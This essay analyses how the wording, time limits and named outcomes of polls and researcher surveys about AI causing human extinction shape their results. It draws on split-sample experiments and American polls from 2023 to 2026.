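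The series suggests that opinion alone can shift by about 10 points between polls taken a year or more apart, so a smaller gap is weak evidence of a wording effect. For polls a few weeks apart, the allowance can be much smaller. When Rethink Priorities asked the same question about everyday worry in April and June 2023, the share who worried only a little or not at all went from 72% to 68%. The gap between YouGov's 44%, from a question with no time limit, and Rethink Priorities' 9% is 35 points, far more than a change in opinion can account for. A change in opinion is also a poor explanation for the 17-point gap between YouGov's 44% in 2023 and the 27% that Jain reports for 2026, since concern was almost the same in the two springs. That argument is weaker, though, because people could become less inclined to call extinction likely while remaining just as concerned about it.

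The national total can also stay steady while opinion within a group changes substantially. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported 61% and 44% in 2026. The question had not changed, but the 19-point rise among liberals was almost twice the range of the national totals in the table.

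This makes the political make-up of a sample more important than it was. If a poll had ten points too many liberals and ten points too few conservatives, the error would have lowered the national figure by 0.3 points in 2023, too little to notice, but would raise it by 1.7 points with the later figures. Most pollsters weight their samples by party or past vote, so the error should usually be smaller. The change since 2023 matters more for comparisons within a group. If one poll asked liberals in 2023 about the next 10 years and another asked liberals in 2026 with no time limit, the second figure could be nearly 20 points higher even if the time limit had no effect.

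## Polls that name different outcomes

Most American polls of 2026 on AI and human survival set no time limit, so different time limits can't explain the gaps between their results. In a poll that ended in early June, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. In mid-September, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and in a poll released two weeks later, 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival. These figures are not directly comparable, because the pollsters named different outcomes and asked people to judge them in different ways. Part of the increase may still be real, because there was a lot of alarming news about AI that summer.

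### What the 2026 polls asked

The 27% comes from the poll that Jain reports, which the online magazine The Argument carried out among registered voters between May 29 and June 3. Jain doesn't give the answer options, so the figure may include people who chose a weak answer such as "somewhat likely". The outcome named in this poll is the narrowest in any of these polls.

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% chose "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. The newspaper describes the outcome as AI "eventually" destroying humanity, while Politico's own summary, quoted by Common Dreams, uses "one day". If the question contained either phrase, it explicitly covered any future date.

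Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The word "future" covers any system not yet built, however far off, so it sets no deadline.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) named a much milder outcome than extinction. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which would include an AI system emptying one family's bank account.

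In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Neither figure is an estimate of risk. People can want AI under human control because they fear extinction, or because they don't want software to decide who gets a mortgage.

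| Poll | Respondents | What respondents judged | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | None reported | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | "Eventually" or "one day" | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, released September 30 | Adults | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | None reported | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
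| CBS News, published September 18 | Adults | Whether they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | None reported | "Most" |

### How 63% and 27% can describe the same public

If The Argument and Politico had polled the same people on the same day, at least 36% of them would have seen a moderate or greater risk without calling extinction likely. Those answers would be consistent, because "likely" usually means close to even odds or better, and a risk well below even odds can still be worth worrying about.

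The word "risk" also lowers the probability needed for a given answer, by an amount that depends on the outcome. In everyday speech, a risk is greater when the harm is worse. A 10% chance of rain is a low risk, but hardly anyone would say that of a 10% chance that their plane will crash. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can therefore call the risk moderate, or even significant, and still say that extinction is unlikely.

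An invented public of 100 people shows how the two results could fit together.

| Number of people | Chance they give to extinction from AI | Do they call it likely? | How they describe the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 95% | Yes | Almost certain |
| 10 | 60% | Yes | Significant |
| 10 | 30% | No | Significant |
| 26 | 10% | No | Moderate |
| 37 | 1% | No | Less than moderate |

In this example, 27 people call extinction likely and 63 see at least a moderate risk, which matches both polls. The median estimate is 10% and the mean is 28%. Such a spread is plausible, since the median for extinction by 2100 was 15% and the mean was 26% when Rethink Priorities asked for percentages in June 2023.

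"Almost certain" is a stronger answer than "likely", so fewer people should choose it. The 17% in Politico's poll is below The Argument's 27%, as expected. If the figures had been reversed, either opinion would have had to change sharply over the summer or many respondents must not have taken "almost certain" literally.

Some respondents who chose "almost certain" may not have meant it literally. The scale also includes moderate and significant risk, and people who feel strongly may pick "almost certain" because it is the strongest answer available. Others may have meant that they were almost certain there was a risk. It would be unwise to report that one in six Americans is nearly certain that AI will destroy humanity.

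Comparisons between groups also depend on which answers are added together. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks the answers down by vote in the 2024 presidential election. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% chose "almost certain", so the two groups don't differ on that answer alone. Adding the people who called the risk significant gives 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters, and adding "moderate" as well gives 61% and 72%. Most of the gap comes from the "significant" answer, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

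In the same poll, 48% favoured a pause in AI development, 31% favoured further development and 22% didn't know. Since 63% saw a moderate or greater risk, at least 15% of respondents must have seen such a risk without choosing a pause.

### What the verb, the outcome and the summer's news contribute

The Argument's poll (27%) and Quinnipiac's (73%) differ in verb, outcome word, population and date, so comparing them directly doesn't show how much of the 46-point gap each difference accounts for. Other pairs of polls have more in common.

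YouGov and Quinnipiac both asked how concerned people were. In spring 2026, 45% told YouGov they were concerned about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on ...", 28 points fewer than in Quinnipiac's September poll. Part of the gap arises because 18% of YouGov's respondents were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Among those who gave an opinion, about 55% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, a gap of 19 or 20 points.

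Quinnipiac's wording probably explains a good part of that gap. YouGov asked about something AI "will cause", while Quinnipiac asked only about a threat and hedged it with both "could" and "potentially", which makes its phrase hard to disagree with.

An earlier Quinnipiac poll gives some support to this explanation. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 80% of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll were very or somewhat concerned about AI, with no outcome named. In September, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The March question covered every worry about AI, including jobs and electricity bills, so the drop would probably have been larger if respondents had understood "a threat to human survival" as the death of everyone. General concern may have risen over the summer, however, in which case the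 gap in September was wider than seven points.

The verb seems to matter at least as much as the outcome word. In spring 2023, YouGov asked about likelihood and got 44%, while Reuters/Ipsos used "could" and got 61%. That summer, a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, found that 76% of voters believed AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The three results differ by up to 32 points, though they were only a few months apart and concern about AI ending humanity did not rise in YouGov's polls over that time. Differences in wording and method can therefore produce most of a gap like the one between 27% and 63%, even if opinion does not change.

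The alternatives offered to respondents also matter. Those who rejected the Reuters/Ipsos statement could only disagree with it. Gallup let respondents choose between describing AI as just the next technological advance and as a novel threat, and found most demographic groups closely split. Sceptics who hesitate to deny that AI could ever threaten anyone may readily choose the first description because it sounds reasonable.

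It is harder to say how much the news added. The Argument finished its poll before the summer, while the two September surveys ran during a period of unusual publicity. According to The Blaze, Public First was collecting answers just as current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were warning that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of humanity's death meant it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

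A question Quinnipiac repeated suggests that general opinion of AI had barely changed. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. In September the figures were 53% and 34%. But the news was about rogue AI agents and the risk to human survival, and people could become more afraid of these dangers without changing their minds about AI at work or at school. The Argument does not seem to have repeated its extinction question since the summer, so there is no direct measure of how much the news changed its 27% figure.

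The balance between the parties reversed between 2023 and 2026. BusinessWorld reports that 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters in the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos survey agreed that AI could threaten humankind. For Politico's poll, The Express Tribune reports 70% for Harris voters and 60% for Trump voters. This reversal fits the rise in concern among liberals that YouGov found, although the totals in the two polls, 61% and 63%, were almost the same.

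The polls also differ in what they imply about who does the harm. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans who use AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of the people who expressed concern about human survival in the same poll may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments. The CBS question excludes that kind of harm by specifying that the models act on their own. "AI destroys humanity" and "extinction because of AI" could cover either kind.

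### Milder and graver outcomes put to the same people

Surveys that ask the same people about several outcomes avoid differences in sample and date. The largest gaps appear in a YouGov survey about technology in general, in which 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The verb was the same throughout, so respondents were clearly paying attention to the outcome. Extinction is not a kind of misinformation, so the ordering rule for severity does not apply here. People may be more concerned about things they have already seen happen.

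In 2013, Randle and Eckersley asked 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia how likely it was that humans would be wiped out within 100 years, and how likely it was that the existing way of life would end (*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, 2015). Neither question named a cause. Of the respondents, 24% put the chance of humans being wiped out at 50% or more, and 54% put the chance of their way of life ending that high. Human extinction would also end everyone's way of life, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. At least 30% of respondents gave a chance of 50% or more to the end of their way of life but not to the end of humanity.

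"Our way of life" is vague enough to cover the loss of cheap fuel or the end of democracy, and some of the 54% may have been thinking of changes they would welcome. The 24% is nearly twice the 13% in the 2018 study of American online workers who gave extinction within 100 years a chance of 50% or more. Separate surveys can differ by 11 points even with the same time limit and almost the same outcome, so the 30-point difference between the 54% and the 24%, which come from one sample, is much firmer evidence than either figure alone.

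The difference was smaller, at 10 points, in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 polling: 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause "a catastrophic event", and 76% believed it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The institute has an interest in high numbers, and both wordings make them more likely. Most people who follow the news can imagine an accident involving AI that they would call catastrophic, such as a failed power grid or a crashed airliner.

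The word "could" may explain why the difference was only 10 points. Nearly everyone who thinks an outcome possible agrees that it "could" happen, so few people accept the milder statement but reject the graver one. Many more would do so if the question required a chance of at least 50%. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 60% and the chance of extinction at 5% would agree with both "could" statements, but would meet a 50% threshold only for catastrophe. A small gap between two "could" items therefore does not show that respondents think the two outcomes almost equally probable. The comparison with Randle and Eckersley is rough because their milder outcome was different, but the same reasoning applies whenever one outcome includes the other.

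The Reuters/Ipsos survey shows the same pattern. Inquirer's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that more than two-thirds of respondents were concerned about the negative effects of AI in general. Nearly as many, 61%, thought AI could threaten civilisation, which is a far worse outcome than most negative effects.

A 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe shows how much people's ideas of severity vary, even when they are given a definition. The full results are in the *Topline questionnaire* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Respondents read that a global risk was an event that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population. Each then saw five such risks chosen at random. For 573 respondents, one of the five was "harmful consequences" of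 AI, described as widespread harm to humans, the economy and the environment.

Of those 573, 28% put the chance of such harm within 10 years at 60% or more, and 44% put it below 40%. Respondents then rated how large the negative impact would be if it happened. Only 15% said catastrophic and another 20% said severe. Despite the words "widespread harm", 22% expected the impact to be minor or minimal. Someone who thought harm from AI was likely may therefore not have been imagining very serious harm.

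Americans do not seem to reserve the word "catastrophic" for extinction. On the same scale, 38% of those who rated weapons of mass destruction expected a catastrophic impact, as did 27% of those who rated major natural disasters and 24% of those who rated food crises. Earthquakes, floods and famines kill large numbers of people but do not come near to ending humanity.

The Forecasting Research Institute removed much of this vagueness in its 2022 tournament by giving its forecasters a definition of catastrophe: the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Under that definition, human extinction is also a catastrophe unless it happens so gradually that fewer than 10% of people die in any five-year period. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 2.13%, compared with 0.38% for extinction. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%, so reporting their 12%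 as an estimate of extinction would overstate it fourfold.

### An answer that joins two outcomes

Later in the same 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked all 2,000 respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. They asked respondents to suppose that it "could be developed one day" and to say how positive or negative they expected its overall long-run impact on humanity to be.

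| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| Don't know | 18% |

The answer that 12% of Americans chose is double-barrelled, which means that it joins two claims and people can accept or reject them only together. The 12% therefore doesn't measure how many expected AI to cause human extinction. Someone who expected machines to run a worldwide dictatorship, with everyone alive but miserable, would have had to choose this answer, and so would someone who expected mass poverty and saw extinction as a remote possibility. Because the answer includes the word "possibly", people could choose it without thinking extinction probable.

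The answer also leaves out some people who took extinction seriously. Someone could have thought there was a 20% chance that such machines would kill everyone and an 80% chance that they would end disease and poverty. Asked what overall impact they expected, that person might well have answered "on balance good". If everyone who expected extinction chose the last option, the share who expected it was between zero and 12%, but the share who thought there was a real chance of it could have been much larger.

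The word "suppose" also matters, because respondents were judging what would follow if high-level machine intelligence arrived, whether or not they believed it would. A person who gave its arrival a 50% chance, and extinction a 40% chance if it did arrive, would put the probability of extinction from this cause at 20%. Many respondents in 2018 did expect it to arrive, with 68% putting the chance of arrival within 50 years at 60% or higher. The condition makes less difference for them, but the 12% is still not comparable with answers to a question that simply asks whether AI will end humanity.

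Pollsters could have avoided most of this problem by offering "extremely bad, but humanity survives" and "human extinction" as separate options. They could also have asked people who chose "extremely bad" what they had in mind.

### Which outcome words a reader may treat as equivalent

News reports often replace a poll's outcome word with another. Politico's question was about AI destroying humanity, but Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes it as being about "the extinction of humanity". The Blaze writes at one point of AI "wiping out civilization". These are different outcomes, because civilisation could collapse and leave hundreds of millions of people alive. The 61% from Reuters/Ipsos has been described in even more ways. Inquirer's article says "threaten civilization", BusinessWorld's says that AI "poses risks to humanity", and Meyer's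 headline calls AI an existential threat.

Headlines can change the verb too. Common Dreams turned Politico's levels of risk into "63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity", though a person can judge a risk to be moderate without fearing it. Android Central titled its article on an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, but the wording in the article is that AI will "maybe even one day destroy us all".

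The table sets out which phrases a careful reader can treat as extinction when the verb and the time limit are the same.

| Outcome phrase | Same as extinction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity "goes extinct" or is "wiped out" | Yes | The 2018 study compared these two directly and found no significant difference |
| "The end of the human race" | Yes, in all likelihood | The meaning is the same, though nobody appears to have tested it against "extinction" |
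| "Destroy humanity" | Only with caution | Most people probably take it to mean extinction, but some may think of the collapse of society |
| "Threaten human survival" or "pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | No | Humanity can survive a threat |
| "Threaten civilization" or "end our way of life" | No | Many people could remain alive |
| "A catastrophic event" | No | People use the word for floods and famines, unless the pollster defines it |
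| "Harm people" | No | Injury to a few people is enough |
| "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction" | No | It mixes people who expect extinction with people who don't |

A figure for a broader outcome still sets an upper limit on belief in extinction. If 54% of a sample give their way of life an even or better chance of ending within a century, no more than 54% can consistently give human extinction those odds over that period. The limit applies only to the same people, the same period and the same probability. When a question uses a permissive verb such as "could", the limit is usually too high to be useful. For example, 86% thought that AI could cause a catastrophic event, which is consistent with almost any level of belief in extinction.

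## Experiments that change only the wording

A split-sample experiment can isolate the effect of a time limit better than a comparison of separate polls. Researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question, so the groups differ only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. Each respondent also sees only one version, so they can't adjust their answer to match an earlier one.

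The versions should also differ in only one part of the question. Few experiments on extinction questions meet that standard, and the best of them surveyed AI researchers, not the public.

### Three versions of a question for AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It was conducted for AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field since 2016. Each respondent received one of three questions at random and answered with a probability. All three named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but differed in the cause and the time limit.

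| Cause named | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23% |
| "Future AI advances" | "Within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26% |

Adding the 100-year limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by 1.8 points. Grace and colleagues don't report whether chance could explain that difference, but their figures are enough to work it out. The standard error of a difference between two means measures how much it typically varies by luck. With *s* for each group's standard deviation and *n* for its size, it is

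√(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂) = √(23²/1,321 + 22.2²/655) ≈ 1.1 points

Chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than about two standard errors, and the 1.8-point difference is only 1.7 standard errors. The true effect of the limit could plausibly be anything from a fall of 3.9 points to a rise of 0.3. The result is therefore consistent with the ordering rule, but also with the researchers having ignored the limit.

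The 100-year limit might have had only a small effect even if the researchers were perfectly consistent. In the same survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Someone who expects such machines by then, and fears what they will do, may think nearly all the danger falls before the limit ends in 2123. A 10-year limit would have been a much stricter test of consistency.

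The change of cause had a clearer effect, and it violated the ordering rule. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction; someone could also use AI to design a plague. Extinction through loss of control should therefore be no more likely than extinction through AI advances of any kind. But the loss-of-control version had a mean 3.2 points higher and twice the median. The gap in means has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred experiments.

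AI Impacts also asked both questions in 2022, each to about 150 people. The medians were the same as in 2023, and the means were 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances. Differences in sample or date can't explain why the narrower outcome, loss of control, had the higher mean.

The doubled median makes the gap look larger than it is. When many people answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, a modest change in the answers can move the median from one to the other. Across the three versions, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. The 51.4% must be from the loss-of-control version, since only that version had a median of 10%.

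The inversion also depends on how respondents understood the question. Some may have taken it to mean "if humans cannot control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" A person can give a higher answer to that question without contradicting themselves, because they are assuming that control has failed.

None of this shows how the public would respond. AI researchers know the subject and have more mathematical training than most people, so they may notice a time limit that other respondents would overlook. They may also have firmer views about timing, which would change how much a given limit affects their answers.

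### Asking for a probability or for a date

The same survey contains a larger timing effect, though it concerns when AI will reach certain milestones, not extinction. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of the respondents to estimate the probability of each milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability of each milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

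A consistent person would express the same beliefs whether the question fixed the period or the probability. But the forecast chance of machines that can do every task reached 50% after 34 years among people given fixed periods, and after 17 years among people given fixed probabilities. AI Impacts' earlier surveys also found later forecasts when the question supplied the period.

If this carries over to extinction, polls that ask for the chance "by 2100" will suggest a lower risk than polls that ask people to name a year. That would fit the Forecasting Research Institute's results for college graduates, whose median date for the end of humanity implied a higher risk than the percentages in the 2018 study.

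In at least one set of answers, 196 of the researchers (7%) also broke the ordering rule by giving lower probabilities for longer periods, even though they saw the periods side by side. Grace and colleagues treated these answers as errors and removed them. Seven of the 196 gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so they may have thought they were dividing the future into separate periods. Others may have mistyped, since every milestone required three numbers.

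Describing the milestone differently moved the dates even further. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later, but the 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

This was not a test of wording alone, because the question about occupations came after items about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The later date still matters for interpreting the 100-year test, because a researcher who expects full automation in 2116 has good reason to place much of the danger after 2123. That researcher should give a noticeably lower answer when the question has a 100-year limit.

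### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the median for the undated question about AI advances was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The median had doubled in a year, while the mean had risen by only two points.

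Portfolio doesn't give separate results for the other two versions, only a mean of 18.2% for all 1,489 answers combined. If about half of those answers again came from the undated question about AI advances, the other two versions must have averaged about 18.1%. We can't tell from the combined figure whether the 100-year limit lowered one of them while the loss-of-control wording raised the other, as in 2023, or whether neither change had any effect.

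The gap between tasks and occupations did persist, with 50% dates of 2042 and 2098.

### Whether every version leans the same way

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He argued in Scientific American that questions framed like these promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He also objected that some of them told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven complained that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

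Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told the magazine that it was important to know whether most AI researchers saw existential risk as a concern. She gave a fuller defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, writing that the survey deliberately asked about extinction in several ways and that every version produced a median of 5% or 10%. She concluded that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. Her argument relies partly on the ordering rule that researchers who see a 5% chance within 100 years should see at least a 5% chance over all time.

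That reasoning works for people whose answers are consistent. But the median for AI advances was 5%, when the same rule implies it should have been at least 10%, the median for loss of control alone. The versions agree well enough to support a rough figure, but they don't show that the researchers had a settled probability in mind.

Agreement between the versions is also weak evidence against Dietterich's objection. All three questions mention human extinction, so if mentioning it raises estimates, it may have raised all of them. Testing his claim requires a question framed differently.

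Another part of the survey comes close to an experiment on wording. Nearly all respondents divided 100% among the possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%, compared with a mean of 16.2% for the undated question about AI advances. "Extremely bad" covers at least as many outcomes as extinction or severe disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that the machines would exist. Both differences should, if anything, have raised the mean.

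The lower mean gives Dietterich some support, since estimates seem to fall when a question gives good outcomes as much space as bad ones. The unchanged median supports Grace. However, the same people answered both kinds of question, with the more direct one at the end of the survey, so respondents were not randomly split between them.

The choice between these questions affects whether researchers appear to have become less worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances rose from 15.7% to 16.2%.

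The random test is relevant to Van Erven's complaint. The loss-of-control version partly describes how extinction would happen, and it drew higher estimates. More specific wording may therefore make a question clearer without lowering people's estimates.

In another experiment, Grace and colleagues tested whether examples of everyday harm changed support for AI safety research. All respondents read a definition whose examples included work on long-term existential risks. For some, the examples also included work on bias in AI models. The difference in support between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.56, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in more than half of such experiments). Across both groups, 70% thought that society should give safety research a higher priority.

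The survey provides little evidence about the effect of outcome wording, because all three extinction questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts chose the broader phrase to include futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people survived. Grace acknowledges that she can't tell how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. Asking half of all respondents about extinction alone would have measured how much the broader phrase changed the answers.

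### "Go extinct" and "be wiped out"

The 2018 study of 395 Americans found no significant difference between these two phrases. It compared them because Spencer Greenberg's earlier studies had used the first, and Randle and Eckersley had used the second.

A study of that size could easily have missed a modest effect. If about half the participants saw each phrase, the standard error of the difference between the means is about a tenth of the standard deviation. The table gives the gap the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 standard errors.

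| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Standard deviation | 16 points | 23 points | 30 points |
| Gap detectable four times in five | 4.5 points | 6.5 points | 8.5 points |

Suppose the true mean for the next 50 years were 6% with "go extinct" and 10% with "be wiped out". A study like this would miss that two-thirds increase about three times in ten. These calculations are approximate because the answers were so skewed.

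A much larger effect would probably have shown up. The phrase is therefore unlikely to explain why Randle and Eckersley's respondents gave extinction within a century a chance of 50% or more nearly twice as often as the 2018 participants did. The answer scale in the earlier survey is a more likely explanation, because it labelled a chance of 2 in 10 a "slight possibility". Respondents who thought extinction only slightly possible might have chosen 20% on that scale but typed 1% or 2% into an empty box.

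The test also says little about outcome words that differ more in meaning, such as "extinction" and "a catastrophe".

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger difference when it changed how people expressed their estimates. It had surveyed 912 college graduates and asked them for percentages. In a follow-up, it showed graduates from the same sample ten example probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1-in-10,000,000 chance that a random newborn will become US president. The graduates then filled in the X in "1-in-X" for each risk.

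| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | The same in odds | Median in the follow-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The ratios come from dividing one X by the other (15 million / 20 = 750,000 and 30 million / 50 = 600,000). By comparison, the 2018 study's median rose twentyfold when the period grew from 50 years to 500. The graduates' median for extinction from AI was 2,000 times higher for 2100 than for 2030, but the difference between the two ways of answering was 300 times larger than that. Among AI researchers, the 100-year limit lowered the mean by only about a ninth.

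The ratio between the two risks changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when the graduates answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. They seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but hardly any idea of how large the risk is in absolute terms.

The follow-up can't show why the estimates fell, because the format and the examples changed together. Odds may make people think of lotteries and other remote chances, while percentages more often describe elections or rain. The examples may have mattered more. The median for extinction from any cause was slightly below the 1 in 10 million given for the future president, so people may have used that example as a reference point. The institute also put the new question to the same sample instead of splitting it at random between the two methods, so some of the change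 may come from answering a second time. However, this is unlikely to explain much of a 600,000-fold fall.

Separating the causes would take four groups. Half of the respondents would answer in percentages and half in odds, and half of each would see the examples of rare events. An even better design would also show some respondents more common events in the same format, such as a die landing on five.

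Grace and colleagues warn that a similar effect might apply to their AI researchers, though they think quantitative training may reduce it. In the FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that a researcher who answers 5% has a minuscule probability in mind. Someone who did, and who felt obliged to give a whole number, would type 0% or 1%. The many answers of 10% and above would also be hard to explain as tiny probabilities. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of superhuman machines also give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest, even though they have had more time to consider other rare events.

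The point about whole numbers is persuasive for the graduates who typed 0% or 1%, but less so for the whole sample, whose median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Unless almost half of the sample had originally answered below 5%, some who had said 5% or more must have switched to a tiny probability. Grace argues more convincingly that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones. A list of rare events can push estimates down, just as a scale from 0 to 100 can push them up.

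### The missing experiment with the public

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied the time limit or the outcome word in a question to the public about extinction from AI. Some recent surveys have reworded earlier questions but put them to different people, so, as with comparisons between polls, any difference in the answers may not be due to the wording.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 AI Impacts' undated question about AI advances. They told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" and had them choose one of seven ranges instead of giving their own number. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range, compared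 with 5% for the researchers in 2023.

The added assumption may have raised the estimates, as Kestin and Soares point out, but so may the audience's decision to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the considerable advances in AI since 2023. The organisers could have estimated the assumption's effect by leaving it out for a randomly chosen half of the audience. The mean rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it, about twice the difference that the loss-of-control wording made among AI researchers.

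A poll of ordinary size could test the effect of the time limit. If a pollster divided 1,000 people equally between a 10-year question and an undated one, and about 30% agreed overall, the pollster would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of eight points. The same 1,000 people could also be used to test the outcome word if the pollster split them into four groups of 250: extinction within 10 years, extinction with no limit, a catastrophe within 10 years, and a catastrophe with no limit. If the time limit had about the same effect for both outcomes, each comparison could still use 500 people on either side.

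## Why a nearer or narrower event can draw more agreement

One claim about these polls is that more people would say AI is likely to end humanity in the next 10 years than would say so when the question sets no time limit. That would reverse the expected order, because extinction within 10 years is also extinction at some point. Good evidence for the claim would come from asking comparable people, at about the same time, two questions with the same outcome word, verb and answer options, one with a deadline and one without. Nobody appears to have published such a pair for AI in which the question with the deadline drew more agreement.

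### The search for a near-term inversion

When surveys ask the same people about several time periods, the share calling extinction likely is larger for longer periods. Rethink Priorities found this for AI, and YouGov found it for extinction from any cause. Neither organization compared questions about AI with and without a time limit. The closest example of the opposite pattern is the 2022 British poll, in which more people expected an extinction event in their lifetime than expected humans to die out within 100 years, but the different question formats could explain that.

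The only comparison of randomly assigned groups for AI comes from AI Impacts' survey of researchers. Adding a 100-year limit slightly lowered the mean estimate, but 100 years is not a near deadline.

The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues tested the effect of a time limit in an experiment, though on another subject, the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. They asked one random group of forecasters how likely the regime was to fall within three months and another how likely it was to fall within six. Daniel Kahneman had predicted that people would weigh the arguments for and against the regime's fall and neglect the period. Ordinary forecasters answered 40% for three months and 41% for six, although a constant risk of 40% per three months would give 64% over six. Superforecasters answered 15% for three months and 24% for six, close to the 28% that a constant risk would give over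 six.

The Syrian question was an extreme case. In Mellers's other studies, ordinary forecasters paid some attention to the scale of the question, though less than they should have. Neither group produced an inversion. But when people nearly ignore the period, even a small influence in the other direction could cause one.

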